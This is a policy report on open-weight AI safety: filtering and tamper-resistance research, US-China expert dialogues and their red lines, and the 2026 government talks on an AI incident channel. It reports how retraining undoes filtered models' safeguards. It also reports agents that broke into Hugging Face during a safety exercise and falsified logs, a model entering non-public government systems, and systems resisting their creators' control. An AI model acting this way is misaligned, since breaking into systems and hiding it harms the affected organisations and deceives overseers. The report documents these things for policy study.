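- Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless test subject. In their largest models, this slowed learning of the subject by a factor of 7,000, measured in computing.
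- Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filtered out medical documents and also trained the model periodically to get worse at predicting some of them. At about a billion parameters, their model needed 20 times as much medical retraining as one with filtering alone to predict medical text as well as an unfiltered model.

The multiples in the last two experiments make the protection sound greater than it is. Glarou and Jaggi's model caught up on medical text after about 2 million tokens of retraining, roughly 0.01% of the amount used to train it originally, though it remained worse than the filtered model at answering medical questions for longer than that.

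Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, question whether filtering caused the resistance in *Deep Ignorance*. A model's weights can take different numerical forms that produce the same answers but respond differently to retraining. By changing only the form, they got a filtered model to learn its training questions about as fast as the unfiltered one. On new questions it still scored slightly lower, at 54% against the unfiltered model's 60%, and the retraining runs lasted only 293 steps. The result seriously challenges the claim that filtering gives durable protection, but it doesn't show that filtering has no effect.

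Filtering also fails when a model can look up the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models answered well when given a passage containing the answer. A second defence blocked this, but no combination of defences withstood both retraining and access to the text. The danger may be smaller than it seems, since a person who can find the passage can also read it. Filtering has also done little to prevent general tendencies, such as producing abusive text, that don't depend on specific facts.

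Partly filtering a model's training data may achieve very little. OpenAI filtered hazardous biology from gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved several other biology datasets. The model still did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a similarly capable OpenAI model trained without the same reduction. Filtering out hacking knowledge poses a different difficulty, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

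### Problems still unsolved

Casper and colleagues, including UK AISI staff, list 16 open problems in five groups: training data, tamper-resistant training, tests of altered models, staged release, and ways to trace models after release. Researchers don't yet know which kinds of harm they can prevent by filtering training data, or how to defend a filtered model that can search the web. They also have no standard set of tampering attacks, so developers' claims of resistance are hard to compare.

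Tracing a model is difficult because compressing or fine-tuning it can erase the hidden marks that identify it. It is also difficult for a developer to prove what it left out of the training data without revealing the rest. Such proofs would be valuable to countries that don't trust each other's companies, but they currently take far too much computing for large models.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* names two existing methods as among the most important: careful selection of training data, and audits in which outsiders have full access to the model and can alter it, as an attacker would. It also recommends releasing models in stages and not publishing the weights of high-risk systems.

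### Which practices outlast release

The table shows which developers have publicly reported using these practices. Others may use them privately.

| Practice | What it still achieves after download | American developers | Chinese developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering training data for safety | The model lacks some knowledge until somebody supplies it | OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, IBM | Moonshot; Alibaba, briefly |
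| Testing a deliberately altered model | Nothing directly, but it informs the decision to publish | OpenAI | None known |
| Staged release for safety | The weights include any fixes made during the delay | None known among the models compared here | Z.ai; MiniMax has promised safety reviews before publishing M4's weights |
| Not publishing the weights | The developer keeps its filters and monitoring | OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, for their strongest models | Alibaba, for Qwen4-Max |

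The first row leaves out large differences. Some of the American companies' descriptions concern data for later stages of training, where filtering probably gives less lasting protection. Google's and Alibaba's descriptions are only a few sentences long. Commercial motives also explain part of the last row. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) points out that there is no common standard for deciding when to publish an advanced model's weights.

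A careful developer can do more to prevent misuse than a careless one, but mostly by making misuse harder or by withholding the weights. Only withholding them keeps a capable attacker from altering them, and even that doesn't help if another developer publishes an equally capable model. Filtering the training data still seems worthwhile because it adds little to the cost of training and can stop people who lack the data or skill to reverse it.

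Moonshot is well placed to measure how effective its filtering is. It could retrain the released Kimi K3.1 Pro until it matched the version trained without cyber restrictions, and publish the cost. Outsiders with enough hardware could run a similar test on the downloaded weights, using Moonshot's published scores as a guide.

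## The forums that bring researchers from both countries together

A developer's caution achieves little if a rival in another country publishes an equally capable model with fewer precautions. This gives Chinese and American researchers a practical reason to talk, and they have met regularly since 2019 despite trade disputes and chip controls. Most of their forums are unofficial, or "Track 2", dialogues among scholars, former officials and company staff.

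### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

The best-known joint statements come from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University in Beijing convened the first meeting in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, near Oxford. Others followed in Beijing and Venice in 2024, Shanghai in 2025 and London in April 2026.

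The Safe AI Forum, a non-profit, runs the series. The organisation began as a project of the research group FAR.AI and became independent in 2025, according to *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025). Much of the known funding is American. Open Philanthropy's *Safe AI Forum operating expenses* records two recommended grants to it totalling $1,167,513, and Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* lists $300,000 in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026 for the dialogues. Local partners share the hosting, and in Shanghai these were the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, which Yao heads.

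The meetings are small, though they have grown. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists 19 signatories for the Ditchley statement and 32 for the Shanghai one. Most signatories are professors or heads of research institutes, but Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, has signed three times.

The meetings last two to four days. In Beijing, the scientists spent the first day discussing technical and governance problems and agreeing on a text. According to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, they presented it on the second day to senior Chinese officials and company heads, including Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the AI company 01.ai. They held similar meetings in Shanghai. IDAIS's accounts of the first four dialogues mention no equivalent session with senior American officials, although some may have been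 among the policymakers who joined the group in Venice.

### How the red lines developed

At Ditchley the scientists proposed red lines without saying what they were. If an AI system crossed one, its operators would have to shut it down immediately, "including all copies", according to Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023). Nobody could shut down every copy of an open-weight model that people had already downloaded. The signatories also wanted governments to require registration of models above a capability threshold, including open-source copies and derivatives.

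Five months later in Beijing, the group drew up a list. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) sets out five things that no AI system should do or be able to do:

- Copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". This includes building new systems of similar or greater ability.
- Take actions to "unduly increase its power and influence".
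- Make anyone "substantially" better at designing weapons of mass destruction, or breach the treaties that ban biological and chemical weapons.
- "Autonomously execute cyberattacks resulting in serious financial losses or equivalent harm".
- "Consistently cause its designers or regulators to misunderstand" how likely or able it is to cross any of the other lines.

The red lines on self-copying, cyberattacks and deception limit a system's abilities as well as its behaviour. This suits open-weight models, since a developer can test for an ability before release but can't supervise the model's behaviour afterwards. But words such as "serious" and "substantially" leave a lot to judgement. GLM-5.3's score on a set of hacking tasks, for example, doesn't show whether the model could cause serious financial losses by itself. The signatories recognised this problem and called for ways to measure the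 red lines before any model came close to crossing them.

At their September 2024 meeting in Venice, IDAIS participants discussed how a developer could prove that its model had not crossed a red line. The *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) proposes early-warning thresholds, levels of ability at which a model might be approaching a red line. Above these thresholds, a developer would have to submit a safety case, a quantitative argument strong enough to convince the scientific community that the system's design is safe. States could require independent experts to approve the safety case before training or deployment continued. The signatories also wanted an international body to bring national safety authorities together, and research into ways for states to check each other's claims.

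The Venice statement's early-warning thresholds resemble the "yellow lines" in the Shanghai AI Laboratory's framework, but the framework did not necessarily take the idea from the statement. The laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, had suggested yellow and red lines two months before Venice, at the 2024 World AI Conference, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025).

The Shanghai statement of July 2025 cited evidence that some existing systems already showed both the ability and the tendency to undermine their creators' attempts to control them. Concordia AI observes that earlier statements had mostly placed these dangers in the future. The Shanghai statement called for red lines that outsiders could verify, mandatory safety evaluations, and research into systems that are safe by design. That same month the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which co-hosted the meeting, reported that no recent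 frontier model had crossed the laboratory's red lines. Both claims can be true, since a model may resist control in an experiment without reaching the laboratory's thresholds.

The London statement is more specific about open weights than any of the other statements. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) reports that participants drafted and signed it over three days. The full text, in Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), focuses on cyberattacks and biological misuse, with only a brief warning about loss of control at the end. The signatories expected groups with very few resources to gain some state-level hacking abilities within a year.

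They asked governments and developers to set thresholds of hacking ability that would trigger testing and a delay before release, and to put them in a "legal compact" instead of relying on voluntary promises. Delays matter most for open-weight models, they noted, because nobody can reverse such a release. For biology, they recommended that open-weight developers filter dangerous knowledge from training data. They called this one of the few measures available but admitted that it would not last on its own, which is consistent with the tampering experiments. They did not recommend a permanent ban on publishing the weights of dangerous models.

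The scientists' warnings have also become more immediate. At Ditchley they wrote of an existential risk in the coming decades, and in London of serious damage within a year. The London warning is about less extreme harm, so the two aren't forecasts of the same event. It is also much easier to check, because the year will be over by late April 2027.

### Brookings and Tsinghua

The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy have held the longest-running of these dialogues, on AI and war, since October 2019. By June 2026 they had held 14 rounds, and each side had published reports on its research along with three reports on AI terminology, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026).

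The terminology work is useful because negotiators may agree to a sentence that means different things in their two languages. In November 2024 the two presidents agreed that humans should keep control of nuclear weapons. Sun Chenghao, a fellow at the Tsinghua centre, would like to extend the principle to other strategic weapons, but the two sides would first have to define which weapons count. He suggests starting that discussion in Track 2.

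He also wants experts to work through conflict scenarios, breaking the use of nuclear weapons into individual steps of deployment and decision-making and identifying where AI adds risk at each one. In his view, a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems is unrealistic, so the two sides need to find red lines both can accept.

His colleague Xiao Qian worries that as AI systems become more autonomous, a government may find it hard to tell a malfunction from an attack and could treat an accident as deliberate escalation. This danger could combine with a separate one, that criminals will download capable models. If a criminal used a Chinese open-weight model to attack an American power company, officials in Washington would have to decide whether Beijing was involved.

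Xiao and the American participant R. David Edelman appeared together in Geneva in the summer of 2026, at a United Nations conference on AI, security and ethics, to describe the dialogue to other countries. In *From Geneva* (Hass and Edelman, 2026), Edelman explains that Track 2 participants can explore ideas while their governments keep "total deniability". He argues that officials rarely have time for a hundred hours of discussion or a fifty-page study, so they depend on outsiders for some of their ideas. Ryan Hass, his Brookings colleague, says that many rounds seem to achieve nothing before one makes a lot of progress.

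Both have spent seven years on this process and have an interest in defending it, but their claims are fairly modest. Edelman concedes that a Track 2 group will never have better access than officials, and thinks its value lies in having better ideas.

### The digital economy dialogue and Carnegie's workshops

The National Committee on U.S.–China Relations, an American non-profit, runs a broader Track 2 dialogue with the China-U.S. Green Fund. Its eighth round took place in Beijing on October 28–31, 2025, and covered semiconductors, AI and mobile networks. Dennis Blair, a retired admiral and former US director of national intelligence, led the eight Americans, and Xu Lin, the fund's chairman, led the 16 Chinese participants. They talked off the record and then published a joint text, the *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025), which doesn't include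 information on who paid for the meeting.

The participants discussed the word "safety". The Chinese word 安全 can mean either safety or security, and they agreed that it doesn't quite match what Americans mean by AI security, which includes weapons, cyber operations and loss of control. This fits what Graylin's contacts close to the Chinese regulators told him. Two officials could sincerely promise to cooperate on 安全 while one was thinking of terrorism and the other of political content.

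The delegates made several recommendations on AI:

- Neither country should launch cyberattacks on the other's AI data centres or critical infrastructure.
- The governments should start talks on AI safety, with a focus on test methods whose results both can use.
- They should jointly promote red lines through the United Nations and invite countries such as the United Kingdom, Canada and Singapore to discuss extreme risks.
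- Leading labs and safety experts should hold a separate, high-level dialogue on loss of control that is "not subject to bilateral pressures".

Test methods are probably the most practical of these. The delegates thought comparable methods, but not identical standards, were a realistic near-term goal. CAISI and Concordia AI could, for example, run the same hijacking test on the same downloaded weights and compare results without either government having to trust the other's laboratory. The delegates also discussed open-weight models, including the strong benchmark results of the Chinese ones, but did not recommend how developers should release them.

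The Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, also holds Track 2 dialogues. Scott Singer, who co-directs its China AI work, convenes some of them, according to the author note in Singer and Munga's *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). In July 2025 Carnegie, Concordia AI, two Oxford groups and two Tsinghua institutes held a workshop in Shanghai on early warning and crisis coordination for advanced AI. Concordia AI's account mentions no joint statement. The workshop followed the Chatham House rule, under which participants may repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. Such a rule allows an official or company employee to speak more freely, but it leaves outsiders almost no way to judge what the meeting achieved.

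### The wider meetings in Shanghai and Singapore

Many of the same people meet each July at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. The 2026 conference drew official representatives from 102 countries and international organisations, and its 1,568 experts included 432 foreign speakers, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026). Most of the programme concerns business, but Concordia AI counted 16 forums on AI safety and governance in 2025. That year, one of the main sessions dealt explicitly with safety for the first time.

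Concordia AI runs its own safety forum there. It reported that the 2024 speakers included Bengio, Zhang Ya-Qin and Zhou Bowen, and that the subjects were safety research, testing, guidance and international cooperation. Bengio and Zhou returned in 2026, along with the American scholar Alondra Nelson, Xue Lan of Tsinghua and the UN official Amandeep Singh Gill. According to Concordia AI, the subjects that year included open weights and AI systems that improve themselves. Brian Tse, who heads Concordia AI, told Sixth Tone that he had noticed more discussion in China of cybersecurity and protecting critical infrastructure.

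Speakers are less likely to admit a problem at these public events than in a closed meeting, but the conference makes private meetings easier to arrange. The 2025 IDAIS meeting ended the day before the conference opened. The Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton attended both, and also met Shanghai's Communist Party secretary and a vice minister of science.

Singapore's government organises the meeting with the widest range of companies. Its International Scientific Exchange on AI Safety brought together more than 100 people from 13 countries on May 18–19, 2026. In July they published a research agenda, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026). The first edition, in 2025, drew over 100 experts from 11 countries, according to *Strengthening global AI safety*. Staff of regulators and government safety institutes contributed to the 2026 edition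 alongside academics and companies, so the meeting is closer to Track 1.5 than to Track 2.

The 2026 edition has a section on open-weight models. Its research priorities include deliberately retraining a model for harm before release, filtering training data, removing dangerous knowledge from finished models and tracing harmful copies. The contributors added a part on making society more resilient because they accept that prevention will sometimes fail. They also argue that rivals can share much of this research and lose little by doing so, as Boeing and Airbus do with aviation safety information. That comparison suits research on tamper resistance better than research on hacking, where a good test of a model's abilities also helps people build a more dangerous one.

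A companion report sets out ten principles for AI agents. Three of them also appear in the agent measures that the Chinese standards committee TC260 issued two months later: an agent should have as few permissions as possible, a traceable identity and human oversight. The Singapore contributors had drawn on Chinese, American and European guidance, so the overlap doesn't show which side learned from the other.

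The *International AI Safety Report*, commissioned by governments at the 2023 Bletchley summit, reviews evidence instead of making recommendations. For the 2026 edition, 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated someone to an advisory panel, but the independent experts who wrote the report had full control of its content, as Bengio and colleagues explain. The first edition, in January 2025, had the backing of 30 countries, including the United States and China, according to the Associated Press (2025). China backed the second edition but the United States refused to, according to Equitable Futures' newsletter *Disappointed But Not Surprised* (2026). If that is right, the American government withdrew its support from the only document of this kind that both governments had backed, although American researchers still worked on it.

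### Drafting a consensus and signing it

According to Casper and Mindermann, three writers, from Harvard, Cambridge and Concordia AI, led the drafting of the Singapore text. Their draft combined research proposals from the *International AI Safety Report* and other recent research agendas. A steering committee and all the participants then sent comments, which led to several rounds of changes before and after the in-person meeting. The aim was to keep the points on which a diverse group broadly agreed.

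This method tends to remove points on which the participants disagree. They could all support research on open-weight safeguards, but the text does not specify when a developer should refuse to publish a model, partly because it covers technical research, not policy. IDAIS brings together a smaller group of people who already share many views, which may be why they could agree to demand legally binding delays in the London statement.

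Agreement between the statements is also weaker evidence than it may seem, because the groups of experts behind them overlap. Eight of the 14 members of Singapore's steering committee, including all four IDAIS founders, had signed at least one IDAIS statement, and Bengio also chairs the *International AI Safety Report*. The recommendation to filter training data appears in all three documents, but it doesn't represent three independent conclusions. Researchers who think extreme risks are exaggerated have less reason to attend the forums, so the statements don't measure how common the views they express are in either country.

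The English and Chinese versions of the London statement contain different figures. The original English gives the stakes as "trillions of dollars and millions of lives", while the official Chinese translation gives them as hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives. Nothing depends on these figures, but a similar error in a capability threshold could cause a serious dispute.

Signing a statement doesn't commit the signatory's employer. The Singapore contributors took part as individuals, and according to the document, their views may not be those of their organisations. Wei Kai, who directs the AI institute at the state think tank CAICT, signed a statement in Shanghai about AI escaping human control. Four months later, CAICT ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority. Wei may have disagreed with the ranking or thought the danger severe but not imminent.

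Zhang Peng, the chief executive of Z.ai, signed the Beijing red lines in March 2024. Under that statement, developers have to demonstrate convincingly that their systems won't cross the red lines. Z.ai's model card for GLM-5.3, published more than two years later, doesn't attempt this. Z.ai never formally adopted the red lines as company policy, but this is still a failure to follow through, because a chief executive has far more power than a professor to carry out the statement. Since Zhang signed it, outsiders can fairly ask him about the omission.

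### Who is missing

The table shows which developers had staff among the IDAIS signatories up to 2025 and the contributors to the 2026 Singapore Consensus.

| Developer | IDAIS statements, 2023–2025 | Singapore Consensus, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | None | None |
| Moonshot | None | None |
| MiniMax | None | None |
| Z.ai | Beijing, Venice | None |
| Alibaba | None | Yes |
| ByteDance | Beijing | Yes |
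| StepFun | Shanghai | None |
| Anthropic | Venice, Shanghai | Yes |
| OpenAI | None | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | None | Yes |
| Meta | None | Yes |
| Nvidia | None | None |
| Ai2 | None | None |
| Amazon | None | None |

The companies behind many of the most important open-weight models are therefore missing from the Singapore list. Neither delegation at the October 2025 digital economy dialogue included an employee of an AI lab. The American delegation included an insurance executive, investors, a trade association's policy chief, and Triolo and Webster, two of the most useful writers on Chinese AI policy.

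These lists don't fully show how developers took part. People can attend a meeting without signing its statement, and the scientists also met executives of unnamed Chinese technology companies in Beijing and Shanghai. The Singapore list gives contributors' employers but not their teams, so it doesn't show whether the contributor from OpenAI has worked on gpt-oss or the one from Google DeepMind on Gemma. Z.ai also helped Concordia AI write its risk framework for open-weight models, and the director of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of mostly American developers, sat on Singapore's steering committee.

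Government testers are also unevenly represented. Staff of the British, Korean and Japanese safety institutes and two people from CAICT contributed in Singapore in 2026, but the list of contributors names nobody from CAISI, which has publicly tested more Chinese models than any other government agency.

DeepSeek's absence is the hardest to explain away. In July 2025 the organisers of China's voluntary safety commitments added a promise to participate actively in global dialogues on AI safety. Concordia AI reports that five more companies joined the 17 original signatories, which included DeepSeek. The company may talk to foreign researchers privately, or avoid conferences altogether. But if its staff stay away, the people who decide when to publish its weights hear about discussions of thresholds and delays only second-hand.

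The delegates at the digital economy dialogue recommended bringing AI companies into future talks, and proposed that the loss-of-control dialogue consist of leading labs as well as safety experts. For open-weight models, the most useful people to invite would be those who run the tests before a release and those who can postpone the release.

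## Talks between the two governments

Scholars and company staff can propose thresholds and delays, but only governments can make them binding. Chinese and American officials have held two publicly known sessions on AI, in Geneva in May 2024 and in New York in September 2026, and their presidents have discussed it at several summits. The two governments often describe the same meeting differently, and one of the most important claims comes only from the American side.

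### Geneva and Lima, 2024

The Geneva meeting on May 14, 2024, followed an understanding Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping reached near San Francisco the previous November. The US called the talks "candid and constructive", and China called them "in-depth, professional, and constructive", according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. The Americans raised the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese objected to American restrictions on their AI industry, especially chip controls. The two governments issued no joint statement and agreed on no project.

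The delegations had different aims. The White House National Security Council and the State Department led the American side and treated the meeting as a way to manage the risks of AI. The foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side, and the agencies that write China's AI rules had only a supporting role. Geopolitechs infers that Beijing mainly wanted to steady its wider relationship with the US. China also wanted the United Nations at the centre of AI governance, which the US did not endorse.

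The governments later agreed to hold a second round, but it does not appear to have taken place before Biden left office in January 2025. The Trump administration at first showed little interest in reviving the talks and concentrated on chip controls. Those controls were probably the main obstacle throughout, since China wanted relief from them and the US did not intend to offer it.

Biden and Xi reached one formal understanding. After they met in Lima in November 2024, the White House announced that both sides had affirmed the need to "maintain human control" over decisions to use nuclear weapons. This was the first time the two countries' leaders had formally agreed that AI should not decide on a nuclear strike. The understanding covers only the decision to fire, not the software used to determine whether an attack is under way.

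### Beijing, May 2026

China announced the current dialogue first. On May 19, 2026, shortly after Trump visited Beijing, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said the two presidents had agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

The White House had made no formal announcement by then, but Trump and his Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, more or less confirmed the plan in television interviews. Trump told Fox News that it was hard to agree on guardrails with a competitor, but that he wanted some. Bessent told CNBC that the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors", a term that includes criminals and terrorists.

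### New York and Washington, September 2026

On September 20, Bessent met He Lifeng, a Chinese vice premier, in New York for the eighth round of the two countries' trade talks. The agenda covered AI, tariff cuts, new councils on trade and investment, and the extension of an earlier trade arrangement. China's commerce ministry said afterwards that the two sides held their "first dialogue" on AI under the trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). The two governments had already discussed AI in Geneva, so this dialogue was the first only under that mechanism.

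Bessent said officials had picked up where they "left off in Beijing" (Mueller, 2026, *US, Chinese officials talk trade, AI ahead of Xi visit*). The Chinese account, reported in Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), called the exchanges candid, in-depth and constructive. Neither description gives any detail about AI. A person involved in the negotiations on the Chinese side later said that time had been very short and that the governments planned to discuss specific issues in November, according to *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a post by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster.

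A chatbot's error may have made the talks more urgent. On September 18, CNN reported that American military analysts had used a chatbot to study intelligence on a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The chatbot wrongly reported that the ship was carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran. Aircraft were already in the air for an operation to board the ship when a senior analyst reread the report and found it baseless. Wang Zhiyuan's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese business site Huxiu, argues that this incident led to the agreement on AI incidents a week later. But the presidents had already agreed in May to hold a dialogue, and neither government has linked the incident to the later agreement.

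That agreement came out of Xi's visit to Washington, which ended on September 25. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, due to meet next by November, and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". China's foreign ministry announced a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" on the same subjects, with another exchange in November. *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026) reports that both governments confirmed the incident channel and promised faster work on military crisis communications.

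The accounts therefore agree on what the governments will set up, but not on what to call it. The White House said that both leaders had chosen "super intelligence" over "artificial intelligence", but Chinese statements still use "artificial intelligence". Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than any human. Trump uses it for AI in general, so a written agreement would have to say whether it covers incidents such as an ordinary model breaking into a hospital's network.

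The presidents also spoke about AI in different tones. Trump wrote before the summit that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is" and that China felt the same way. Xi said at the White House that both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control, according to AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). On September 28, Guo called the dialogue an "important pathway" and repeated that China wants the UN to have the central role, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

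### Shenzhen and military decisions

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, during the summit of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC). According to the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should work together to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control". The account doesn't mention military decisions.

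Bessent, who had attended, went much further the next day. He told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. However, the American broadcaster VOA reports that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. His account fits Xi's general position, and there is no particular reason to doubt that the presidents discussed the subject. But without a text, China could later describe the agreement quite differently.

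Bessent's own descriptions also vary, with one covering "any" military decision and another only "major" military operations. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how the agreement would work or how anyone would monitor it. The two governments would have to decide which operations are major and how much a person must do.

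Involvement is also a weaker requirement than the "human control" in the Lima text. People were involved at every stage of the cargo ship case and still nearly acted on the chatbot's mistake. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations.

The two militaries have their own channels. Defence officials met in Washington on November 2 and 3 to discuss crisis communications, and another group met in Shanghai later that month to discuss unsafe encounters at sea, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). Public accounts of the meetings don't mention AI, though they would be natural places to turn Bessent's sentence into rules. Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin, who also met in Shenzhen, did address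 nuclear risks in a joint statement, but they agreed only to keep discussing them.

On November 20, Trump made the broader claim that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. He gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Earlier that week, he had told the APEC summit that the US opposed any "globalist regulation" of AI. The two positions are compatible if he objects to worldwide rules but would accept a deal with China.

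### Did the November session take place?

There appears to be no public report that the meeting took place. Shortly after the Shenzhen summit, the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that both sides had confirmed November 27 as the date. Three days before that date, a caption in Abiri's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), in the Chinese business publication Caixin, still described the meeting as due in November. As of December 5, neither government seems to have published an account of it.

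The officials may have met quietly or postponed the session. Trade is a plausible reason for a delay, though this is only a guess. VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) reports that Washington announced plans on November 25 for a 20% tariff on China. The November 27 date may also be wrong, because it comes from a single newspaper report.

The presidents' next chance to discuss AI is the G20 summit in Miami on December 14–15. Trump told Fox News that Xi would attend, according to AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). The meeting would be their fourth of 2026. Neither government appears to have announced plans to discuss AI there, and the trade truce, which expires on January 10, is likely to take up much of the presidents' time.

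### What the incident channel is for

In a November speech in the United States, Bessent said the channel will let either government promptly warn the other about a serious AI incident, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. For instance, if an American company's AI agent broke out of a test and entered a Chinese power company's network, Washington could tell Beijing it was an accident before anyone there treated it as an attack.

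The governments have not said publicly what counts as a reportable incident, who will staff the channel, or what either side must do after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

The threshold makes a large difference. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo suggests that a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other online resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Two incidents from 2026 show how far apart these tests are:

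- Nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide it by falsifying logs. This would meet Triolo's test, but it might not meet Chan's.
- An OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service in June. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached individual patients' records. Australia is a third country, so this might meet neither test.

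Wang writes that the governments have not settled who judges whether a threat is serious, and that China does not want the US to set the threshold alone. Yuyuan Tantian calls for agreed rules on which events to report, how quickly and with what information, and for consequences if a government fails to report. In his published remarks, Bessent promises prompt warnings but mentions no penalties.

A government can report only the incidents it knows about. Triolo told VOA that both countries would first need to require their major AI companies to report serious incidents to their own governments. No US federal law requires this. California requires reports, but they go to the state government.

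Open-weight models make incidents harder to report. If a criminal group runs an altered copy of Kimi K3 on rented machines, Moonshot and the Chinese government may both be unaware of it. The victim's government would probably find out first. Bessent has described a channel for each side to report incidents involving its own models, but it isn't clear whether a copy retrained by outsiders still counts as China's. The channel could still be useful if the victim's government used it to ask whether Beijing was involved.

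### Why trade officials are in charge

He Lifeng and Bessent lead the AI talks as well as the trade talks, as the commerce ministry confirmed in CCTV's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (2026). This is a big change from Geneva, where diplomats and national security staff were in charge, and neither government seems to have explained it. The most likely reason is that the trade mechanism already existed and its leaders had met many times. Bessent is also the lead American official on overall relations with China, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*.

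Both men are senior enough to get a decision from their presidents, which a group of technical officials might struggle to do. But the arrangement exposes the AI talks to trade disputes. Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, said in September that chip export controls were not on the agenda, according to Wang. Even so, the US restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips on November 16, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, under a rule that Bessent's department had helped write. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures that week, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*.

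The public record doesn't show who provides the technical knowledge. CAISI would be an obvious choice on the American side, but neither government has announced a role for it. Wang notes that no Chinese body has clearly taken responsibility for the incident channel. The CAC and the industry ministry at least had supporting roles in Geneva.

### Whether open weights are on the agenda

Neither government has publicly listed open-weight models as a subject for the dialogue. The table shows what each side has said it wants to discuss. The Chinese column includes the topics Yuyuan Tantian expected for November, which are not an official agenda.

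| Topic | American officials | Chinese officials and state media |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings about incidents | Yes | Yes |
| Human control of AI | Yes | Yes |
| Shared definitions of serious risk | Not mentioned | Yes |
| Testing models before release | Yes | Not mentioned |
| Keeping dangerous abilities from non-state actors | Yes | Not mentioned |
| A larger role for the UN or other countries | Trump opposes global regulation | Yes |
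| Open-weight releases | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

Two of the American topics bear fairly directly on open weights. Bessent said in November that he expected the governments to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, the last point at which a developer can keep the weights private. He has also spoken of stopping cyber and biological weapons capabilities from spreading to non-state actors, and any serious effort to do that has to address models that anyone can download. In May, however, he had just been discussing new models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, so he may have been thinking mainly of closed models.

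Both governments may prefer to avoid the subject, since each has open-weight developers of its own. After Shenzhen, Bessent said that American labs needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks. That concern could equally be a reason to put those models on the agenda. He Lifeng's side would be fairly well prepared to discuss them, because the commerce ministry already registers Chinese companies' open releases.

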